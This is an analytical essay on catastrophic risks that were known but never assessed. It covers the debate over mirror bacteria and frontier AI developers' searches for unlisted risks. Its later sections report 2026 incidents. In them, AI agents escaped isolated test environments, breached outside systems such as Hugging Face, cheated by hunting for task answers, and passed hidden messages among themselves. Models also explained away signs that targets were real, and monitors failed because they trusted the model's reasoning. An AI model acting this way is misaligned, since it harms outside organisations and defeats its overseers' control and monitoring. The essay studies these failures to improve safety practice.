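Chemists issued the 1992 warning in response to the first mirror-image protein. In *Opening remarks* (2025), Smith quotes them as writing that mirror life "would have built-in immunity to attack" from normal life. They added that anyone planning to make it should first consider such matters in detail.

When *Wired* magazine asked the biologist George Church about mirror pathogens in 2010, he at first replied that they could not infect us, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, a post on the forum LessWrong. That is probably true of viruses, which can reproduce only by using the machinery of the cells they infect. Experts at a UK meeting summarised in the Government Office for Science's *Mirror life* (2025) thought a mirror virus could not use a natural cell's machinery. But bacteria can reproduce on their own. Church later signed the 2024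 warning.

*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how mirror bacteria became a research goal. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation. They settled on mirror bacteria, which might produce new drugs and shed light on the origin of life. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," recalls John Glass, a synthetic biologist who was there. He also recalls that no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist was in the room.

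That year the foundation awarded $4 million to a group that hoped to "design, construct and safely deploy" mirror cells (Ireland 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Agencies in China and Europe funded related work.

### The private inquiry

Around 2016, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, began compiling files on catastrophic biological risks. Someone in its biosecurity group suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019, the funder began supporting biosecurity research by Kevin Esvelt of MIT. Esvelt read about immunology, microbial growth and predation, and became worried.

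Esvelt was not an expert in all these fields, so he looked for people who could correct him. In February 2022 he described the problem over dinner to David Relman, a Stanford specialist in microbes and infectious disease. Relman could not find a mistake, so he took the question to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, hoping that one of them would, but none did. "Something about it was new to every person," Relman told Ornes. He then worked with the Nobel laureate Jack Szostak and others to see whether they could argue that mirror life would not be catastrophic. By early 2024 this had become a formal investigation, in which experts tried to refute the hypothesis that mirror cells would threaten human existence.

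Several of the scientists changed their minds. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, was dumbfounded that she had not seen the danger earlier. The immunologist Timothy Hand was unworried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against almost any shape. He then realized that the earlier stages of an immune response, in which cells have to detect an invader before antibodies become relevant, might fail. Glass went through the arguments and counterarguments with Relman and a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy, and started to feel ill at the thought of where 20 years of his work might lead.

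In Ornes's account, no single new experiment persuaded the researchers. They combined facts already known in separate fields, as Molina and Rowland did with CFCs. Unlike Molina and Rowland, Open Philanthropy had set out to look for dangers.

The *Science* article appeared in December 2024 with a 299-page technical report. Adamala and colleagues say that most of them were sceptical at first and that some had made creating mirror bacteria a long-term goal. Their change of mind is some evidence for the argument, because some of them had a professional interest in rejecting it. But the 38 authors are a selected group, since anyone who remained unconvinced would presumably not have signed.

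### Unawareness, inattention or a missing assessment?

WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) says that scientists had discussed the risks informally for decades, but that nobody had assessed them thoroughly. For science as a whole, this was mere awareness, because the danger had been in print since 1992 but nobody had estimated its probability or seriously tried to.

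Individual scientists differed in their awareness of the danger. Church had thought of mirror pathogens and dismissed them, like a roulette player who knows about the 00 pocket but thinks that this wheel doesn't have one. Many people at the 2019 workshop were probably unaware of the danger in Steele and Stefánsson's broad sense, because they could not have taken it into account in their decision without further reflection. According to Glass, nobody had thought to seriously examine the immune-system concerns that others had already raised, which sounds more like inattention than a missing concept. The grant's promise to deploy mirror cells "safely" suggests that the applicants expected some hazards, though it doesn't show that they had thought of this one.

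Part of the danger may have been new to everyone. "Immunity to attack" is a broad description, and the later inquiry split it into more specific possibilities, such as an infection that the body never detects. This refinement would explain why Relman's experts all found something new in a 30-year-old idea.

"Awareness without assessment" seems the best short description of the case, and inattention helps to explain why the risk went unassessed for so long. Relman says the argument seemed almost purely theoretical 20 years ago. Later, chemists did not realise how far biologists had come with synthetic cells, and biologists did not realise how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become, so mirror bacteria seemed more remote to both groups than they were.

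### Which steps have evidence

The argument for catastrophe has several steps, and the support for them varies.

| Claim | Support | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Natural phages could not infect mirror bacteria | Established knowledge of how phages work | Very little |
| Immune responses would be much weaker | Experiments on individual mirror proteins | How the body would respond to a whole cell |
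| Mirror bacteria could grow in a host | Some nutrients in the body have no handedness | Whether they would grow fast enough to do harm |
| They could spread in the wild | A comparison of likely birth and death rates | Both rates |
| Someone could make one | Progress in related research | When, and whether anyone would try |

In Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025), Szostak said it was "absolutely 100 percent sure" that mirror bacteria would resist phages. Others use words that are harder to turn into numbers. In The Sainsbury Laboratory's *TSL Scientists Advise on Plant Risks of "Mirror Bacteria"*, the plant scientist Nick Talbot says a mirror bacterium would "very likely" be able to infect some plants.

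The claim about spreading in the wild rests on a comparison of birth and death rates. In slides from April 2025, also titled *Mirror life* (2025), members of the group say that mirror bacteria would probably reproduce somewhat more slowly than ordinary ones, because they could use fewer foods, but would die at a substantially lower rate. Suppose an ordinary population is stable because it has one birth and one death per cell per day. If mirror bacteria had 0.7 births and 0.2 deaths, their numbers would grow by 0.5 per cell per day and double about every 33 hours until something else limited them. With 0.1 births and 0.2 deaths, they would die out. The conclusion depends on which rate falls further, and nobody has measured either.

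### Why there is no agreed probability

The organisers of an October 2025 workshop in Washington asked an audience of about 125 biosafety officers, scientists, ethicists and policy staff how risky it would be to create mirror life. Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel (2025) report in *A New Social Compact to Grapple with “Mirror Life”* that 36 per cent answered "don't know". Another 34 per cent chose "very" or "extremely" risky, 27 per cent "moderately" and 3 per cent "slightly", and nobody chose "not risky at all". These answers cannot be turned into a probability, because "risky" covers both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.

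An overall estimate would need at least three probabilities: that someone makes a mirror bacterium, that it escapes if made, and that it causes a catastrophe if it escapes. Suppose two experts agree on 0.1 for the first and 0.5 for the second, but one puts the third at 0.5 and the other at 0.001. Their overall estimates are 0.025 and 0.00005, which differ by a factor of 500.

It is hard to estimate how likely someone is to make a mirror bacterium, how likely it is to escape, and how much harm it would then do. Whether anyone makes one depends partly on how people respond to the warning. Data on laboratory escapes are poor, and the microbiologist Michael Imperiale points out in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) that nobody knows whether laboratories have reported all their accidents. The harm from an escape would depend on an organism that has never existed. The National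 Academies' *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Synthetic Cells* (2026) adds that "unknown unknowns" can make quantitative analysis of such new cells unreliable.

The overall catastrophe is therefore still at the level of mere awareness, even though scientists know far more about it than they did in 2019. They don't share a ranking of it against other risks either. The biotechnologist Andrew Ellington puts mirror life at "about position 382" on a list of things that might harm humanity, while Esvelt would clearly put it much higher.

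People can decide whether to create mirror bacteria without agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose creating a mirror bacterium would bring one unit of benefit and a catastrophe would do a million units of harm. Creating it is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe, once it exists, is below about one in a million. For the two experts above, that chance is 0.25 and 0.0005, so both should oppose creating it. The benefit seems small because chemists can already make useful mirror molecules by other means. Not creating mirror bacteria is also close to a secure rule in Grant and Quiggin's sense. James Smith, who leads the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit that grew out of the inquiry, told Ornes that he thinks nobody really believes we should make mirror life on the present evidence.

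### The sceptics and the replies

Most of the dispute is about how likely the catastrophe is and how much research to restrict because of it. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, Ellington argued that mirror bacteria would be at a "gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. In the example's terms, he expects births to fall further than deaths. Adamala and colleagues accept that mirror bacteria would find less food, but think that freedom from predators could make up for it. Participants at the National Academies workshop raised a related concern about survivorship bias, because biologists base their expectations on organisms that exist today, which are the ones that succeeded.

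Other critics doubt that the immune system would be so ineffective. Sugars called glycans occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even on ordinary pathogens, and the immune system recognises both. Sweere (2026), in *Innate immune responses to mirror molecules*, partly accepts this argument. Certain glycan interactions, antimicrobial peptides and a set of blood proteins called complement might still work against mirror bacteria, but nobody knows how well.

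The experts at the UK meeting pointed out that reversed molecules might also stop a mirror bacterium from causing disease in some of the usual ways, such as invading cells. They did not know whether this would outweigh its ability to evade the immune system. But they thought it might do harm simply by growing, as a cancer does, and taking up space, oxygen and nutrients.

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China who makes mirror molecules, argues that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science" and that a broad moratorium on early research could deprive patients of useful drugs. The group expects mirror bacteria to be possible in 10 to 30 years. There was some consensus at the UK meeting on "at least decades", though participants could not rule out a breakthrough. An early warning does little harm if it only discourages people from building the organism, but Zhu's objection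 is stronger against restrictions on molecules with medical uses.

There is also a precedent for overestimating a new biological danger. The legal scholar Alta Charo told the National Academies workshop that the US government's worldwide threat assessment listed gene editing as a weapon of mass destruction in 2016, but later assessments downgraded and then dropped it. By then scientists had learned a great deal about gene editing by using it, which they cannot safely do with mirror bacteria.

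Esvelt says that nobody has made a serious attempt to refute the hypothesis that mirror life could wipe out everything. At least one outside body, Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety, has examined the 2024 analysis, and it supported the key findings, according to *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025). Smith's organisation has sponsored much of the other discussion. It requested the National Academies workshop, helped to pay for the one in Washington and sponsored the session at which Sweere spoke. Sceptics were free to speak at these events, and some did, but a separately funded critical review would be more reassuring.

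### The response so far

Two of the *Science* authors wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a conference at Asilomar in California that February, nearly 100 people joined them in signing a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Conferences followed in Paris and Manchester. Another took place in Singapore on 28 September 2026, according to KZ24's Russian-language news report *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

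UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, but Charo notes that there is no way to enforce it. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other funders have said they will not fund research towards mirror organisms. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. On 9 March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published *Mirror Life*, a brief that calls for "red lines" and suggests a global forum to define them.

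In the Washington poll, 80 per cent of respondents said that governments should already be considering regulation. But there was no majority for or against prohibiting research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms, with 27 per cent in favour, 31 per cent opposed and 42 per cent unsure.

### Research that could bring the danger closer

Making a mirror bacterium would be the direct way to find out what it would do, but the research is supposed to help people avoid making one. The experts at the UK meeting concluded that many of the risks will remain unknown unless mirror life comes into being.

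Adamala and colleagues suggest studying how the immune system responds to individual mirror molecules, and developing ways to detect mirror bacteria. They insist that this research should not produce the bacteria or any key precursor. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has listed low-risk experiments and offers grants for them. Its biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told Ireland that checking whether the immune system would miss mirror bacteria "shouldn't be hard" with a laboratory and funding.

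Experiments on molecules can test parts of the argument, but researchers must then infer how a whole organism would behave. A strong immune response to several common mirror molecules would weaken the case for alarm. A weak response to a few would be less informative, because a bacterium carries many other kinds of molecule that the body might react to.

Even cautious research may increase the risk. The UN advisory board warns that continued progress with mirror components could make a mirror organism cheaper and simpler to create. Some knowledge could also be dangerous in itself. Esvelt thinks the main remaining uncertainty is which kind of mirror bacterium would do the most damage, and an answer would be as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

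In Grant and Quiggin's example, a study of a risky project costs 1 and has no effect on the hazard. If a study of mirror life cost the same but raised the chance of a catastrophe by one in 100,000, and the catastrophe caused a loss of 1,000,000, the study would add an expected loss of 10. It would have to raise the expected value of later decisions by more than 11 to be worth doing. If hardly any result would persuade people to create mirror bacteria, the study has little value for that decision. It could still help them prepare countermeasures or decide which work on mirror molecules to allow.

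Adamala and colleagues would reconsider their opposition to creating mirror bacteria if "compelling evidence" showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous. Charo, drawing on the debate over human gene editing, argues that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is in effect a prohibition. If the evidence could come only from a living mirror bacterium, this moratorium would be permanent in practice, because it forbids making one. Esvelt accepts that the pause may have to last indefinitely, but other supporters of a moratorium should say which results from safer experiments would change their minds.

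The hardest decisions concern research between single molecules and living cells. Adamala would stop the research before anyone makes a mirror ribosome (ribosomes make a cell's proteins). Zhu wants to develop one because it might produce medicines more efficiently. Ellington has doubts about the danger, but he suggested at the National Academies workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if nobody ever put it into a cell.

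Gillum and colleagues report support for "evidence gates", scientific milestones that trigger a review before work can continue. A gate is useful only if reviewers place it before the dangerous step, and they have to choose its position while still unsure which step that is. If they place it too late, the research they meant to review may already have given other laboratories what they need to continue the work on their own.

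## Frontier AI: duties to look for unlisted risks

As with mirror bacteria, many experts agree that AI could cause a catastrophe but disagree about how likely it is. Stefánsson uses human extinction through AI as his example of mere awareness. Experts offer probabilities for it, but he doubts that anyone should base decisions on those numbers, or even on comparisons drawn from them.

### Do the experts' guesses amount to a comparison?

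In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. Some respondents estimated the chance that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and their median answer was 5 per cent. Others estimated the chance of the same outcome arising from people's inability to control AI systems, and their median answer was 10 per cent. This narrower event cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the answers probably depend partly on the wording.

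In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists debated catastrophic risks with "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events. The median specialist put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Months of debate barely narrowed the gap, but both groups thought AI more likely to cause extinction than nuclear war or an engineered pathogen.

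This shared ranking is not enough to raise the risk to the comparative-probability level, because the figures for nuclear war and pathogens it is compared with are also guesses. Wagner and Weitzman could compare extreme warming with a draw from an urn because they had research on how temperature responds to carbon dioxide. The tournament's ranking mainly reflects what two groups believed before the models of 2025 and 2026 existed.

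The ranking of dangers that the specialists and superforecasters share also leaves many decisions open. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 and would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and that extinction would be a loss of 1,000. At the specialists' estimate of 3 per cent, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.03 × 1,000 = 3, so they would adopt the measure. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent, the benefit is 0.38, so they would not. Stefánsson's classification therefore still seems about right.

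"Extinction through AI" is also a very broad description, like "all other problems" in the fault tree for a car. Someone can take the outcome seriously without having thought of the events that would cause it. AI developers therefore keep lists of more specific dangers, and some have promised to look for dangers missing from the lists.

### OpenAI's "unknown unknowns"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) committed the company to a continuing search for "unknown unknowns". OpenAI was then tracking four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It wrote that this list was "almost certainly not exhaustive".

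The company's Preparedness team had to look for new categories of risk by following research and watching how people misused the models, and it reported every month. To add a category, the team made its case to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which assessed the case and passed it to the company's leaders. The leaders made the decision, but the board could overrule them.

OpenAI had chosen its categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" that any catastrophe it could reasonably envision would have to cross. The reactor analysts reasoned similarly that a large release of radioactivity requires the fuel to melt. A tripwire can catch a scenario that nobody has imagined if it depends on, say, a model that can act for long periods without help. But OpenAI could check its tripwires only against scenarios it had already envisioned.

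The framework's sample scorecard had a row for unknown unknowns, with a rating of "low" both before and after safeguards. The ratings were placeholders, but it is hard to see what evidence could ever support one. No test measures a danger that nobody has described, unlike a model's ability to help with a cyberattack, which OpenAI can test.

OpenAI also asked the public to suggest unusual but plausible risks. *Frontier risk and preparedness* describes the contest, which offered $25,000 in credits for using OpenAI's models for each of the ten best entries. In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, the company's then head of preparedness said that it would never think of some unknown unknowns by "just sitting in the room and thinking deeply", but would discover them by releasing models carefully and seeing what people did with them. Careful release is a sensible way to find misuse that starts on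 a small scale, but like monitoring at a reactor, it depends on some early warning.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains the choice of categories differently. In place of a separate search for unknown unknowns, its section on that choice describes a "holistic risk assessment". OpenAI draws on its own research and, where appropriate, on outside experts, industry bodies and the US government. It tracks a capability if the resulting risk meets five criteria:

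- Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars.
- People could not already cause it with the tools available in 2021.
- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Capabilities that do not meet all five criteria but could contribute to severe harm may become "Research Categories". OpenAI develops tests for these and describes how the harm could happen. The Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can recommend changes.

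The first two criteria mean that OpenAI must understand a danger fairly well before tracking it. That is reasonable for a list meant mainly to trigger tests and safeguards. But the criteria apply only to dangers that someone has already found, and the account of the holistic assessment does not make any particular team responsible for looking for others.

The 2025 version also removed persuasion from the list and made nuclear and radiological threats a Research Category. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that it mostly needed society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, thezvi complained that the company was downgrading or excluding key areas of risk.

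### The EU code and other developers

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the AI Act. If developers of the most advanced models sign its safety chapter, they must always assess four risks: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

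Developers must also look for other risks. For each model, the developer compiles a list of possible risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It should draw on research not specific to the model, such as literature reviews, forecasts and interviews, and on information about similar models, including accidents and near misses. It must also consider warnings from the EU's AI Office. The developer then judges which of these risks are "systemic", considering, for example, how fast the harm could spread and whether it is reversible. It must analyse and limit any that qualify, along with the original four.

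This process specifies more sources than OpenAI's holistic assessment, but the developer still decides what to add. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public summary of how the company complies with the code and a California law, has the same four categories as the code. These include harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had dropped the closely related category of persuasion from its own framework. OpenAI defines the risks covered as "foreseeable and material", which seems to exclude any risk that nobody has foreseen.

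Other developers' policies also concentrate on named dangers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares them and finds nine shared elements, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, thorough testing, and internal and external oversight. None of the nine is a search for unlisted risks. The closest is an intention to update the policy periodically, which lets a developer add new dangers but doesn't provide a method for finding them.

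### Testing without a fixed list of questions

In open-ended testing, people try whatever they think might make a model behave badly, instead of working through prepared tasks. The EU code calls for such testing in order to reveal unexpected behaviour. The testers do not need a description of every part of the system, unlike engineers who use structured methods on reactors.

More than 100 outside testers spent several months testing GPT-4o before OpenAI released it in 2024, according to the company's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages. OpenAI reported that during testing the model, which can speak aloud, occasionally imitated the user's voice without being asked. Few people would have thought to test for this, but impersonation with artificial voices was already a familiar danger, so testing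 revealed a new way for a known harm to happen.

### The models that escaped their test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to test how well the models could exploit security weaknesses. Separate copies of a model, called agents, began pooling their findings by leaving messages for one another in shared software.

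The agents were mostly trying to cheat by finding the answers to their tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages.

OpenAI had already listed the danger that models might escape. In its 2025 framework, it included "Undermining Safeguards" among its Research Categories and warned that models able to get around isolation or monitoring could weaken the company's control over every other risk. The Stack relays a *Financial Times* report that someone had warned OpenAI of a possible breakaway hacking incident after models escaped their environments in earlier tests.

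OpenAI appears to have thought an escape from this test unlikely because it had checked the test's isolation and assumed it would hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not run its monitors on these tests. The danger was therefore listed but misjudged, like the tsunami at Fukushima.

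Cooperation between agents is a better candidate for an unlisted danger. OpenAI sometimes trains agents to work together, and it believes this behaviour spread to agents that were supposed to work alone. The 2025 framework mentions models colluding with the systems that oversee them, but its categories do not describe agents from separate tests organising themselves into a group. In the terms used for awareness growth, this danger is probably a refinement of "models undermine safeguards".

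The agents' first message dates from 12 May, and later that month an internal team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, the security team began repairs that eventually erased the agents' messages. The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had found a new way to communicate.

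The people leading the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. By then, people had thought of the danger, but knowledge of it was poorly shared. Much the same happened to the engineer's warning before Three Mile Island.

### A test that was connected to the internet

OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began to check its own records. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude had entered real systems belonging to three organisations.

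Claude's task in each test was to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests. The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

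In the clearest case of a wrong assumption about a test, the low estimate of risk depended on a connection that nobody had checked carefully enough. Anthropic observes that a test containing only fictional targets may look low-risk, and such a test cannot harm outsiders if it is truly isolated. But as Ord and colleagues argued about safety reports, an estimate close to zero is only as reliable as the argument behind it.

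The open connection explains only part of what the models did. At first Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September, after further analysis, it concluded that the models had behaved badly in two ways. In their reasoning, they tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and they kept pursuing their tasks when this could cause harm. The company had reported milder forms of both problems before, so it did not count them as a new kind of failure.

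Even so, Anthropic acknowledged that its testing before release "did not anticipate" the incidents. It had never run a security exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no intended solution within its limits, though each problem was known separately. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic thinks its tests probably still have other gaps.

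### How one discovery led to another

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of these records at random would have had about a 4 per cent chance of seeing any of the six. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting its review because it knew from OpenAI's announcement what to look for. A published incident report can thus help every other developer look for a risk that one developer did not foresee. It is less useful for finding the next unforeseen risk, which may look quite different.

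Automatic monitoring has a similar limit. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring in place. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In September, when another model reached the internet during training, the system flagged it within 15 minutes. These are good results, but by then OpenAI knew what kind of behaviour to watch for. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring also adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

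Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the targets as simulated, and these monitors relied on that description. This resembles a common-cause failure in a reactor, because one mistaken assumption caused both the model's restraint and the monitors to fail.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now tests containment by having teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents they should be isolated from. The goals of these tests come from the July incident, but the models choose their own methods, so they may find routes that no engineer has considered.

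People outside the companies have also made discoveries. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the internet during the institute's own tests. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so fixing a faulty connection would not have prevented the incident.

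Outside reviewers' findings depend on what a company lets them examine. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis of the OpenAI incident. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the events that best show why the company did not recognise the danger sooner: the observations in May, the alert in June and the response on 5 July. Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader. It gives METR access to records from before and after the incidents and lets employees share confidential information with METR's investigators.

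### Can anyone audit a search for unknown risks?

A regulator can check whether a developer has tested a model for its ability to help with biological weapons, but not whether the developer has found every danger, because nobody has a complete list to compare with the results. If a company reports no new risks, it may have searched carefully and found nothing, or it may hardly have searched. Critics can therefore object that a duty to find unknown risks is unenforceable. When OpenAI promised such a search in 2023, the outside audits it planned covered its scorecard tests and the related safeguards, not the search itself.

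Developers also have a reason not to look too hard for unlisted risks, since a new category brings new tests and may delay a release. Like the proponent in Grant and Quiggin's example, they gain little from a thorough search.

An auditor can examine the records left by a search for unlisted risks. She can ask who took part, which sources they used, which candidate risks they rejected and why, and what happened after each alert. The EU code supports this approach by requiring developers to describe their search for further risks in their reports to the AI Office. An auditor at OpenAI in June 2026 could have asked who had followed up the internal team's observation from late May without having to imagine agents organising themselves through a message board.

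An auditor could also measure part of a search's quality by planting problems for the developer to find. If she hides 20 faults in a set of test environments and the developer's staff find 12, their detection rate for faults of that kind is about 60 per cent. This does not measure how well they would find kinds of fault that neither they nor the auditor has thought of, and staff could learn to pass such checks without becoming more curious. An audit of the process can therefore show that a search was careless, but not that it found everything.

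Anthropic's investigation offers some evidence that outside scrutiny helps even when the reviewers do not know what is missing. The July review had overlooked a set of test records, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material to share with METR. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.
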